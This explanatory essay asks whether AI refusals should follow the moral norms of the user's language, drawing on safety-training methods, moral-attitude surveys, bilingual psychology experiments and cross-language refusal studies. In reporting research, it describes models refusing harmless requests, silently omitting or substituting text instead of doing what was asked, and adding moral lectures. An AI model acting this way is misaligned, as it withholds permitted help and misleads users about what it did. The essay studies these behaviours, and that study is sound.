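# Should an AI model's refusals follow the moral norms of the language it is spoken to in?

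## What would it mean for a refusal to follow the norms of a language?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on one. Most of these assistants take questions in dozens of languages. They refuse some requests, which means they decline to do all or part of what the user asked. Researchers have found that the same request can get help in one language and a refusal in another. People who speak different languages also often disagree about right and wrong, which raises the questions of whether the differences in refusals are related to these moral disagreements and whether they should be.

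The recurring example is an adult who has already decided to move in with a partner they are not married to, and who asks a model only for help with a letter telling their parents. The user writes in English, Dutch, Arabic or Indonesian, and the four versions are faithful translations of one another. None mentions a city, a nationality or a religion.

Moral norms belong to the speakers of a language, not to the language itself. Roughly, a refusal follows the norms of Indonesian if the model declines because most Indonesian speakers think the conduct is wrong, and would stop declining if they came to think otherwise. A model that turned down the Indonesian letter because it misread the Indonesian word for "partner" would not be following anyone's norms, even if the user's parents were pleased that it refused.

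### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model continues a text in the manner of its training text. If the Indonesian advice columns in the data mostly disapprove of unmarried couples living together, a base model that continues such a column will probably produce disapproval too. A model can pick up moral norms this way without anyone deciding that it should.

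Languages supply very unequal amounts of this text. Commercial developers seldom publish their proportions, but researchers who train small models do. In the 25-gigabyte mixture used in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), English web text makes up 36.9%, Indonesian 0.9%, Arabic 0.7% and Dutch 0.3%, so there is about 130 times as much English as Dutch. *TokEval* (2026), which uses a mixture of the same make-up, reports a 266-fold gap between Russian and Tamil and describes most real datasets as about as uneven. Counts of the web depend heavily on method. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* counts pages instead of sites and puts English at about 20%, Arabic at 3.65% and Indonesian at 2.02%. English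 comes first in both counts, though Chinese nearly matches it in the second.

A base model has little settled habit of declining anything. That comes mostly from safety training, the later stage in which human or automated judgements teach the model what to decline and how. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. They first attach a written policy to a sample request, have a model reason about the policy and answer, and throw out the unsafe answers. They then train on the remaining answers with the policy taken away, so that the model learns to apply rules it can no longer see. After that comes practice with scores. Each answer receives a score for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

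*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer that plainly breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. Suppose the policy allows the letter about moving in. A good draft and a curt refusal both have *s* = 1, but the draft might score 0.9 for helpfulness and the refusal 0.1, so training pushes the model towards writing the draft. The curt refusal would be a false refusal, which is a refusal of a request that is harmless by the developer's own standards.

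That push acts directly only on the requests in the training set, and the safety data that outsiders can inspect are mostly in English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only, and found in their own experiments that safety training in English alone carries over unevenly to other languages. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty supported many languages, but developers reported safety training and testing in more than one language for only five. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, still describe the available data as centred on English in both language and culture.

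A model may have learned what Indonesian writers think of cohabitation from their texts, but learned which requests to decline mostly from English examples. It is hard to tell from a refusal alone which training produced it.

### What counts as a refusal

A model can refuse outright to write the letter, or it can write one that announces the new flat but leaves out the partner. The second response is a partial refusal, which is more troublesome if the model does not mention the omission. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat encyclopedia articles on social issues. The models sometimes refused without saying so, by summarising the article, cutting passages or substituting other text. At one point DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was asked to repeat a text about Taiwan and instead produced one that described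 the island as an "inalienable part of China".

Other responses deliver the whole letter but still annoy the person who asked for it. A hedged answer adds a caution, such as that the parents may take the news badly or that some countries forbid the arrangement. An answer with moral comment adds a judgement, such as that couples ought to marry first. Neither is a refusal under the definition above, but researchers classify these answers differently, which affects the refusal rates they report. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies an answer that does the task but adds ethical remarks or a disclaimer as a "partial refusal". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, consider only whether the model carried out the task, so they would count the same answer as full compliance. If a model lectured every Arabic-speaking user but still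 wrote the letter, the first method would record a partial refusal every time and the second would record no refusals.

Li and colleagues also sorted refusals by the reason the model gave. They put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and in 77% of cases the reply did not do what the user had asked. Of these replies, 70% gave an ethical reason (the act was harmful, improper or illegal), 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% cited an inability. The choice of reason matters a good deal for the letter, though hardly at all for a request for help in a stabbing. A model that cites its rules reports a company's decision, whereas a model that calls the move wrong takes a side in a disagreement between the user and, quite possibly, the user's parents. The percentages come from plainly harmful requests and may not hold for a letter like this one.

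### Language, culture, country and law

The language of a request often does not show which culture its writer belongs to or which country's laws apply. A woman in Utrecht whose parents grew up in Morocco may write to the model in Dutch and to her parents in Arabic. A Lebanese Christian, an Egyptian Muslim and a Syrian atheist share a written language but may agree on little about marriage. Neuwinger and colleagues treat language and culture as separate dimensions of a model's behaviour because translating an English request into another language usually leaves its English-speaking setting intact.

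Law can change separately from language and morals. When Indonesia's new criminal code took effect on 2 January 2026, nobody's language changed, and presumably hardly anybody's morals did. The previous code had dealt only with adultery involving married people, according to Polri's *Only Married Partners and Parents Can Report Cohabitation Offenses* (2026), a news item from the national police. The new one also punishes unmarried couples who live together. PBS's *Indonesia's new penal code takes effect, marking historic break with colonial law* gives the sentence as six months.

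A prosecution needs a complaint from close family. For an unmarried person that means a parent or a child, as an article on Verfassungsblog (2022) explained when the code was new, so the letter goes to the people who could start a case. (This was the position in January 2026, when ten petitioners asked Indonesia's Constitutional Court to review the provisions, according to the court's own news report, MKRI's *Open University Students Revise Petition on Criminal Code Law Review* (2026).) A careful friend would mention this to a user in Indonesia, and perhaps a model should too. But the user needs the warning because of where they live. Someone in Jakarta who writes in English needs it, and a Dutch citizen in Rotterdam who writes in Indonesian probably does not.

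The relevant law can also be one that applies to the developer rather than the user. Dai and colleagues included 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. DeepSeek refused 31.36% of the articles on these topics in English and 30.51% in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 0.4%. If the language of the request had driven DeepSeek's refusals, its English and Chinese rates should have been far apart. The researchers suggest that many of the refusals amount to compliance with Chinese law, which applies to the company whatever language its customers use. The topics refused did differ somewhat by language. The English refusals more often concerned freedom of speech and liberalism, while the Chinese ones more often concerned the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

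### Which requests are in dispute

Some requests concern serious harm that people condemn almost everywhere, such as murder or the sexual abuse of children. The norms against these are universal norms, meaning that people think they bind everyone, whatever their community. Models already refuse most such requests, and Li and colleagues recorded non-compliance in 95% of cases for violent crime. Local knowledge still matters here. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be a slur against people of Asian descent whom the speaker sees as Westernised. A model that learns this can apply the same rule against demeaning people that it already applied in English to one more case, without adopting a different morality.

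Manners are at the other end. In a letter to one's parents, an Indonesian writer addresses them as *Bapak* and *Ibu*, father and mother, where an English writer uses "you". A Dutch writer has to choose between the formal *u* and the familiar *je*, and an Arabic writer may well open with a wish of peace. These are local norms, which bind only the members of a particular community, and hardly anyone would want a model to ignore them for the sake of consistency.

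The middle group is conduct that some societies condemn and others permit or even protect, such as premarital sex, homosexuality, abortion, blasphemy and drinking alcohol. Surveys show that some countries differ greatly on premarital sex. The argument about language and refusals is mainly about this middle group, which includes the letter.

The group is hard because the people who disagree seldom regard their own view as a local norm. Someone who condemns sex before marriage usually thinks it is wrong for foreigners too, and someone who defends the couple's freedom to choose usually thinks everybody has that freedom. Many people on either side would reject the description of their view as "the norm of our community". The sorting also depends on how widely people agree, not on how grave the matter is. A person who believes that abortion is killing will class it with the serious harms, even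 after learning that others class it differently.

### Three policies

A developer could handle the middle group in several ways. A uniform policy gives the same request the same decision in every language. A language-tracking policy follows the moral norms that prevail among speakers of the prompt language, which is the language the user writes in. A context policy lets the decision vary with declared context, but not with prompt language alone. Declared context is whatever the user, or the organisation deploying the model, states about place, community, purpose or beliefs.

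The uniform policy doesn't specify where to draw the line. A developer that refused the letter in all four languages would be as uniform as one that wrote it in all four, so anyone who favours uniformity must also argue for a particular standard. The language-tracking policy presumably yields a letter in Dutch. For Arabic and Indonesian, someone must first decide how large a majority makes a norm "prevail" and whether disapproval of cohabitation extends to help with a letter about it, since parents who dislike the arrangement may still prefer an honest letter to silence. A developer with a context policy could have the model write all four letters when the user says nothing more, add the legal warning for a user who mentions living in Jakarta, and let a religious counselling service instruct the model, in any language, to leave such letters to its staff.

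The way models behave today does not settle which of these policies is right. Experiments can in principle show why models' refusals vary between languages, but whether they should vary is a normative question. Suppose that a model declines the Arabic letter more often than the English one because it had too little safety training in Arabic. This does little to weaken the case for language-tracking, since a defender can reply that the model ought to have varied for a better reason. Suppose instead that the model picked up its disapproval from Arabic text. That would not prove the defender right, because text reflects its writers' prejudices as well as their considered morals, and the people who write a great deal online may not be typical of those who speak the language. The cause still matters to developers, because one that wants uniform decisions has to know what to repair, and one whose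 neglect of Arabic led to the refusals cannot honestly describe them as respect for Arabic speakers' values.

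## How far do moral norms differ between speakers of different languages?

Surveys of moral opinion sample people by country rather than by language, so anyone who wants a figure for Arabic or English speakers has to combine national ones. This matters a good deal for Arabic, English and Spanish, whose speakers in different countries can give very different answers, but hardly at all for Japanese, since nearly all its speakers live in Japan.

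### How the surveys work

The World Values Survey (WVS) has polled national samples on morals, religion, family and politics since 1981. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. According to the European Values Study, a partner survey that shares many of the questions, the two surveys' combined data cover more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions. An eighth WVS wave began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*.

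The World Values Survey asks for an effective sample of 1,200 adults in any country of more than two million people, and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. An effective sample of 1,200 is as precise as 1,200 people drawn purely at random. Any adult living in a private household is eligible, whatever their citizenship or language. In most countries interviewers question respondents in person, but in the Netherlands respondents fill in a web form.

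The central team supplies the questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and each national team translates it into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, which compares models with the survey, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) count more than 50 translations. National teams don't have to translate it into languages below the 15% threshold, so an Arabic speaker in Utrecht is part of the population under study but will probably have to answer in Dutch.

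For the questionnaire's moral items, respondents rate actions from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and the numbers in between have no labels. The actions include homosexuality, abortion, divorce, casual sex and sex before marriage. King's College London, in *A growing liberalisation* (2023), counts answers of 8 to 10 as "justifiable", 1 to 3 as "not justifiable" and the rest as "maybe justifiable".

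Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, words its question differently, asking people whether they personally believe that something is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue (*Topline questionnaire*, 2026). Pew's article *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers that more than 30,000 people gave in early 2025. That survey did not cover sex between unmarried adults, the topic closest to the letter about moving in. Pew had asked about it in an older survey of 40 countries, as *What's morally acceptable?* explains, and Inter Press Service gives some of the results.

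### What people in different countries say

The table compares the surveys for six countries. The second column comes from the older Pew survey. In the other columns, the first figure is the share who called the act justifiable in the WVS (8 to 10 on the scale) and the second is the share who called it morally unacceptable in Pew's 2025 survey.

| Country | Sex between unmarried adults: unacceptable | Homosexuality: justifiable / unacceptable | Abortion: justifiable / unacceptable | Divorce: justifiable / unacceptable |
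|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 97% | 2% / 93% | 2% / 93% | 7% / 45% |
| Nigeria | 77% | 2% / 96% | 2% / 86% | 5% / 55% |
| Japan | under a third | 44% / 21% | 17% / 18% | 42% / 7% |
| United States | under a third | 44% / 39% | 24% / 47% | 38% / 23% |
| Germany | under 10% | 67% / 5% | 29% / 15% | 57% / 5% |
| Spain | under 10% | 53% / 7% | 41% / 27% | 58% / 7% |

On sex before marriage, the gap between Indonesia and Germany is close to the largest a survey could find. Disapproval was almost as common in Egypt (90%) and Pakistan (94%) as in Indonesia, while smaller majorities disapproved in China (58%) and India (67%). These figures are more than a decade old, and opinion can change a lot in that time. Evans and colleagues found that the share of Kenyans who call divorce unacceptable fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%.

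Countries differ much less over other conduct. In every country in the 2025 survey, most people said that a married person's affair is unacceptable, from 53% in France to 92% in Indonesia and Turkey. Fewer than one in five people called contraception unacceptable in 19 of the 25 countries. By comparison, the share who called homosexuality unacceptable ranged from 5% in Germany and Sweden to 96% in Nigeria.

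Countries do not fit neatly on a single scale from strict to permissive. In the WVS data from King's College London, 44% of Japanese respondents called homosexuality justifiable, but only 4% said the same of casual sex. In Greece, 21% called homosexuality justifiable and 29% said so of casual sex. In the Pew survey, Italians were far more accepting of homosexuality than Americans, but 71% of Italians condemned gambling, compared with 29% of Americans.

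Countries that share a language can still differ widely on moral questions. English is the official language of Nigeria and the main language of Australia, but 96% of Nigerians call homosexuality unacceptable, compared with 15% of Australians. Abortion is unacceptable to 60% of Mexicans and 27% of Spaniards. In the World Values Survey, 33% of Moroccans and 17% of Egyptians called divorce justifiable. Germans, the Dutch and Swedes speak different languages but are within three percentage points of one another on homosexuality.

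Something similar is true of everyday conduct. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) describes a study in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, yet their ratings differed. Most participants were students, so the study probably understates how much whole populations differ.

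### The two axes of the cultural map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the World Values Survey (WVS) in a map on which each country is a point. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as a measure of how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. *Cultural values and digital gap* places opposition to abortion and divorce at the traditional end. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and concerns how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to their kin.

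The letter relates to both axes. Parents might object to the move because their religion forbids it or because they expect a say in whom their child lives with, and a family could feel strongly about only one of these reasons.

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed 40 WVS items and found that two underlying dimensions accounted for 81% of the differences between national averages. A country's position on the map therefore gives a fair idea of how its inhabitants answer a large batch of questions, but a much poorer idea of how they answer any particular one, as Japan and Greece illustrate. Because each point is a national average, it doesn't show how much the inhabitants agree with each other.

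### Disagreement inside countries

They often agree rather little. Pew's 2025 figures allow a rough calculation. Score each person 1 if they call an act unacceptable and 0 if they do not, and give the 25 countries equal weight. If *p* is the average of the national shares, then

total variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

and the part of it that lies between countries is the variance of the 25 national shares. For homosexuality *p* is 0.35, the total is 0.228 and the between-country part is 0.075, which is 33%. The other two-thirds is disagreement among people who live in the same country. The between-country part falls to 26% for abortion, 16% for divorce and 6% for affairs.

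National figures in the survey ranged most widely on homosexuality, so these percentages are unlikely to be much higher for the other items. But they depend on which countries are included. Ten of the 25 are in Europe and none is an Arab country. A set with more countries at the extremes would give a larger between-country share.

The United States shows how much people within one country can disagree. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 59% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats consider homosexuality morally wrong, almost exactly the national figures for India (59%) and Japan (21%). In the raw American WVS file from 2017, which IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) tabulates, 17% of respondents chose 1 (never justifiable) and 35% chose 10 (always). The mean works out at 6.5, but only about 8% of respondents chose 6 or 7.

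Age can divide people as sharply as political party. King's College London reports that 66% of people aged 18 to 24 in the United Kingdom call casual sex justifiable, compared with 19% of those over 65. Religion matters too, though people who share a religion can still disagree. Evans and colleagues found that 93% of Muslims in Indonesia call abortion unacceptable, while a third of Muslims in Israel do.

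Some countries are less divided. The figures on homosexuality, 93% in Indonesia and 5% in Sweden, leave little room for internal disagreement. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens agree with each other tend to be the ones whose values differ most from the rest of the world. So "the norm in this country" describes some countries reasonably well and others hardly at all.

### Are countries drifting apart?

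The World Values Survey comments on its map that humanity is going through "an emancipatory moral progression", as richer and better-educated generations become more secular and more individualistic. This might make countries more alike. Jackson and Medvedev tested this with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put all 40 items on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of the country means in each wave. A rising standard deviation means that countries are moving apart.

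Variation between countries rose for 27 of the 40 items. From the first wave to the last, it increased by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Divorce and abortion were also among the seven items that diverged most. On average, respondents in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more permissive, while averages in Asia and Africa changed little. The mean for divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

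There are two reasons to be careful with the largest of these numbers. First, when nearly everybody disapproves of something, countries have little room to differ, so some of the later divergence reflects a very low start. In Great Britain, only 12% of people called homosexuality justifiable in 1981, against 66% in 2022, according to King's College London. Second, the early waves covered few countries, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis on 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. They still found more distinctive values in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s. Most of the divergence seems to have happened before about 2010.

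Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more similar in their values. The association between geographical closeness and similar values roughly doubled over the period, from 0.16 to 0.35 on a standardised scale. Wealth remained the best predictor of which countries resemble each other, and shared religion was also a predictor. The researchers found no general trend towards more or less disagreement within countries.

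### Does the same question mean the same thing everywhere?

Some pairs of figures in the table look odd. Only 7% of Indonesians called divorce justifiable in the WVS, but fewer than half called it unacceptable in Pew's survey. In Japan, 17% said abortion was justifiable and 18% said it was unacceptable. Many people evidently hold a view in between, or don't see the question as a moral one. Pew's questionnaire lets them say so, and 29% of Japanese respondents said abortion is not a moral issue. On the WVS scale such a person has to choose a number, and we don't know whether they choose 5 because they are torn or 10 because they see nothing to justify.

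People asked about "abortion" also have to imagine their own case, such as a teenager who was raped or a married woman who wants no more children. In Pew's survey, 26% of Israelis and 20% of Poles volunteered that it depends on the situation. American and Australian respondents could not give that answer because their questionnaires did not include it. The American version also used "morally wrong" where the others used "morally unacceptable".

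The setting may matter as well. Pew's interviewers met Indonesian respondents in person, while Australians answered mostly online. A person who privately sees nothing wrong with premarital sex may hesitate to say so to a stranger in the living room, especially in a country where 97% say the opposite. Some of the distance between countries could come from this kind of caution. (It would still be informative, since people usually hide opinions only where a norm against them exists.)

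Statisticians check for this sort of problem by testing for measurement invariance. Roughly, a set of questions is invariant if people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers wherever they live. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found that the indices behind the cultural map fail such tests across most countries. Welzel and Inglehart replied the same year, in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, that an index of national values can be sound even if its items correlate differently among individuals in different countries. They argued that an index should be judged by whether it predicts what it is expected to, such as how democratic a country is.

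That reply is a better defence of the map than of the individual questions that bear on refusals. If Spaniards and Germans differ by ten points on the acceptability of abortion, the cause might be translation, answering habits or a real difference, and the survey alone cannot settle which. But no plausible quirk of wording could produce the 88-point gap between Indonesia and Germany on homosexuality.

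### What moral psychologists have found

Surveys record people's moral judgments but seldom the thinking behind them. Psychologists have tried to uncover that thinking by giving people in different places the same story and varying its details.

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, used stories about acts that are offensive but hurt nobody. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her toilet with it. In another, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife, in twelve groups of 30 that differed by city, age and social class. They asked whether the act was wrong, whether someone should stop or punish it, and whether it would be all right in a country where it was the custom. A person who condemns the act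 even in that country is treating the rule as universal rather than local.

Students at elite universities mostly thought the acts in the stories were matters of convention or personal taste. Most other participants, particularly those of low social class, thought the acts were morally wrong. How much a story upset these participants predicted their verdicts better than whether they saw any harm in it. Class made a larger difference than city, and well-off students in Brazil and the United States resembled each other more than they resembled poorer people in their own cities. This complicates a policy of matching refusals to the user's language, because both groups of Brazilians speak Portuguese.

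Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, asked adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies about acts such as theft and battery. Participants tended to condemn an act less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved it. So people may apply a norm less strictly outside their own community, even if they state it in universal terms.

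Most readers will think taking someone's bag on purpose is much worse than taking it by mistake. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, Barrett and colleagues (2016) tested how widely people share that view. They read short stories to 322 people in ten societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Himba herders in Namibia, villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa, a Ukrainian village and Los Angeles. The stories covered theft, battery, poisoning a water supply and breaking a food taboo. The person acted deliberately in some versions and accidentally in others, and participants rated how bad the act was.

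Everywhere, people took intentions into account to some degree, but they did so much more in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village than on Yasawa. The degree also depended on the offence, and some groups thought that poisoning the water was about equally bad whether or not anyone meant to do it. Some of the variation may come from how people understood the question, since "How bad was it?" can sound like a question about the damage rather than about the person who did it.

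Later work in Fiji makes that explanation less likely to be complete. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues compared indigenous Fijians on Yasawa with Indo-Fijians and North Americans. The indigenous Fijians judged accidental harms more severely than the other two groups did. Their judgements also changed the most when the experimenters prompted participants to think about a character's thoughts, as one would expect if they do not normally dwell on other people's thoughts when assigning blame. The Indo-Fijians live in the same country, so the difference here corresponds to community rather than state.

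Trolley dilemmas have been tested on much larger samples. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the participant must say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save them. In the switch version, someone diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the loop version, the side track leads back to the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. In the footbridge version, someone pushes a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers collected on a website in ten languages. Overall, 81% of participants accepted the sacrifice in the switch version, 72% in the loop version and 51% in the footbridge version.

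The order was the same in all 42 countries, but levels of acceptance differed substantially. They were lower where people have few chances to replace their friends and associates. The researchers suggest that people in such places have more to lose by seeming willing to sacrifice a companion for a better overall outcome. That explanation does not fit every close-knit community. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a farming population in Nicaragua, found high acceptance of sacrifice among people living in small settlements among relatives. The website's visitors were volunteers with internet access, probably younger and better educated than their compatriots, and such people may differ less across countries than others do.

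The strongest evidence for agreement comes from ethnography. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. They found 962 passages that described one of these behaviours as morally good or bad, and 961 described it as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where openly taking something from another person could be admired as a show of strength.

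The score of 961 out of 962 leaves room for moral disagreement, because the study does not measure how people rank these goods when they conflict. Indonesian parents who object to the move might appeal to deference and family loyalty. Their child might reply that an honest letter *is* a form of respect. Both sides would be drawing on the same list, and that list would not settle who was right. The list also omits sexual conduct, where the surveys find some of the widest disagreement.

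Questionnaires about moral foundations fall between these two kinds of evidence. They measure how much weight people give to broad moral concerns. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised the best-known one using data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of society psychologists have studied most.) The new version measures care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity with six statements each. Equality and proportionality replace the old version's single heading of fairness, because wanting everyone to get the same turned out to be a distinct concern from wanting rewards to match contributions.

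In the main cross-cultural study, 3,902 people from 19 populations answered the new questionnaire. The six concerns were recognisable in every population, but the connections between them varied, and the most central concern was not the same everywhere. So two populations can both value purity but attach it to different parts of life.

Together, the studies suggest that people differ least on general goods, such as helping kin and returning favours, and on some basic contrasts, such as that between diverting a trolley and pushing a man. They differ most on sex, family and religious duties, and on whether an act that harms no one can be wrong. Differences in how much weight they give to intention fall somewhere in between.

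### What happens when one person switches language

The comparisons so far are between different people. Experimenters have tested more directly whether people's moral judgments depend on the language they are using, by asking similar bilinguals the same question in two languages.

The best-known experiments are in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) by Costa, Foucart and colleagues. They gave trolley dilemmas to people who had learned a second language mostly at school, and randomly assigned them to read in their native language or the foreign one. In the first experiment, with 317 participants from several countries, 20% would push a man off a footbridge when reading in their native language and 33% when reading in the foreign one. The second experiment had 725 participants, either native Spanish speakers who had learned English or native English speakers who had learned Spanish, and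 the figures were 18% and 44%. Language made no difference in the switch version, where 81% and 80% were in favour of diverting the trolley.

The second experiment is good evidence against the conclusion, suggested by the title, that each language has its own morality. If English carried a more calculating morality than Spanish, Spanish speakers should become more willing to push when they read in English, and English speakers less willing when they read in Spanish. In fact, both groups became more willing. In both conditions, the participants were reading a language they had learned later and knew less well.

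Researchers still disagree about why using a foreign language changes people's moral judgments. A popular explanation is that words learned in a classroom stir less feeling than words learned in childhood, so the thought of pushing a man to his death is less horrifying. Another is that a foreign language slows people down and makes them think harder. *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* (Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments designed to separate the two. Participants using a foreign language were less inclined to follow the rule against killing, but no more concerned with saving the greatest number, which favours the explanation that people feel less.

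The effect extends to the kind of conduct the letter is about. In *How Foreign Language Shapes Moral Judgment* (2015), Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian found that people judged offensive but harmless acts, such as consensual incest between adults, less harshly in a foreign language. An Indonesian who reads about cohabitation in English may disapprove a little less than she would in Indonesian. But a Dutch speaker who reads about it in Indonesian should also disapprove less than she would in Dutch, if she disapproves at all, even though Indonesia is a much stricter country.

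Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that people on average become more willing to sacrifice one person when using a foreign language (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021, *The Foreign Language Effect on Decision-Making*; Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022, *Not All Bilinguals Are the Same*). The average shift is much smaller than the 26 points in the second experiment by Costa and colleagues, and it varies with the kind of bilingual. Čavar and Tytus (2018), for example, found no effect among Croatian speakers who lived in German-speaking surroundings and knew German very well. If German carried its own moral norms, these people should have absorbed more of them than classroom learners do.

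For bicultural bilinguals, who have lived in two cultures as well as learned two languages, language does seem to move answers towards one culture or the other. Ross, Xun and Wilson (2002), in *Language and the Bicultural Self*, asked Chinese-born students in Canada to describe themselves, some in Chinese and some in English. Those who wrote in Chinese mentioned their group memberships more often and agreed more with Chinese cultural views. Those who wrote in English answered much like other Canadian students. Here the direction of the shift depends on which language is used, as defenders of language-tracking would hope.

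Even so, the language seems to remind people of a culture they already know. *One Individual, Two Identities* (Luna, Ringberg and Peracchio, 2008) compared Hispanic American women who had taken up both cultures with women who were fluent in both languages but belonged to one culture. Only the bicultural women interpreted advertisements and other material differently in Spanish and in English. Other reminders can have the same effect. *Two Languages, Two Personalities?* (Chen and Bond, 2010) found that Hong Kong bilinguals behaved differently depending on whether their interviewer was Chinese or white, as well as on the language spoken.

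Most of these studies measured self-descriptions, personality or reactions to advertising. Few asked for moral judgements, so it is unclear how far a bicultural person's view of something like cohabitation would shift between languages. A woman who grew up between Jakarta and Rotterdam might well think of her grandmother when she writes in Indonesian and of her flatmates when she writes in Dutch. A Dutch student who learned Indonesian from a textbook has no such family associations with the language, and learning its grammar will not give her any.

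## Do models refuse differently in different languages?

A model could behave quite differently from the people in the experiments on bilinguals, so researchers have to test it directly by making the same request in several languages and counting the refusals. The counts usually differ, sometimes by a lot, but which language gets the most refusals depends on the model and the request. Few of these studies used requests on which cultures disagree.

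### Harmless requests

The sharpest difference is between English and Swahili. For *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) wrote 50 unfinished sentences, such as "If a [group] was successful, people would think...". They filled the gap with groups defined by race, religion, age, disability, nationality and four other characteristics. This gave 4,900 English prompts, which they translated into Swahili with Google Translate. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to finish each sentence in a few words.

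GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, or 3.4%, and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Refusals were most common for "Black person" (17.8%), "Asian person" (11.8%) and "Jewish person" (8.9%). Zhang and colleagues call these percentages refusal rates, but they match 30, 20 and 15 out of the 169 refusals. If each group appeared in all 50 sentences, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 about a Black person, or 60%.

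Native speakers who checked the Swahili prompts found faulty grammar and tenses, a literal translation of "mixed-race" and an invented word for "Sikh". Zhang and colleagues say the gap in refusals has nothing to do with translation quality. That goes a little too far, because a model can hardly react to a group whose name the translation has garbled. But to explain the gap, bad translation would have to account for all 169 cases, and the faults they list do not involve the three groups refused most.

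The researchers classify the English refusals as false refusals because the sentences are neutral and a model can finish them without insulting anyone. GPT-5.2's refusals did not follow a consistent rule against stereotyping, even though a sentence like "An Asian person is known for..." practically invites a stereotype. It finished almost 97% of the English sentences, and 43% of its English answers contained a stereotype, according to the model that classified them.

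A moral norm of Swahili speakers seems unlikely to explain the gap. The best such explanation is probably that the English refusals reflect an American sensitivity about race that East Africans do not share. But people with that sensitivity object to demeaning endings, and they could finish the sentence about a successful Black person without one. GPT-5.2's answers about race also contained stereotypes more often in Swahili (51%) than in English (39%). For that to follow a Swahili norm, Swahili speakers, most of whom are Black, would have to mind racial stereotypes less than English speakers do. Gemini, given the same sentences in both languages, refused none of them.

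Models do not always refuse less often in Swahili than in English. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, OpenAI's older GPT-4o model refused none of 400 questions in English, six of 400 in Swahili (1.5%) and eight of 400 in Zulu (2%). These counts are small, and three newer models refused almost nothing in any language.

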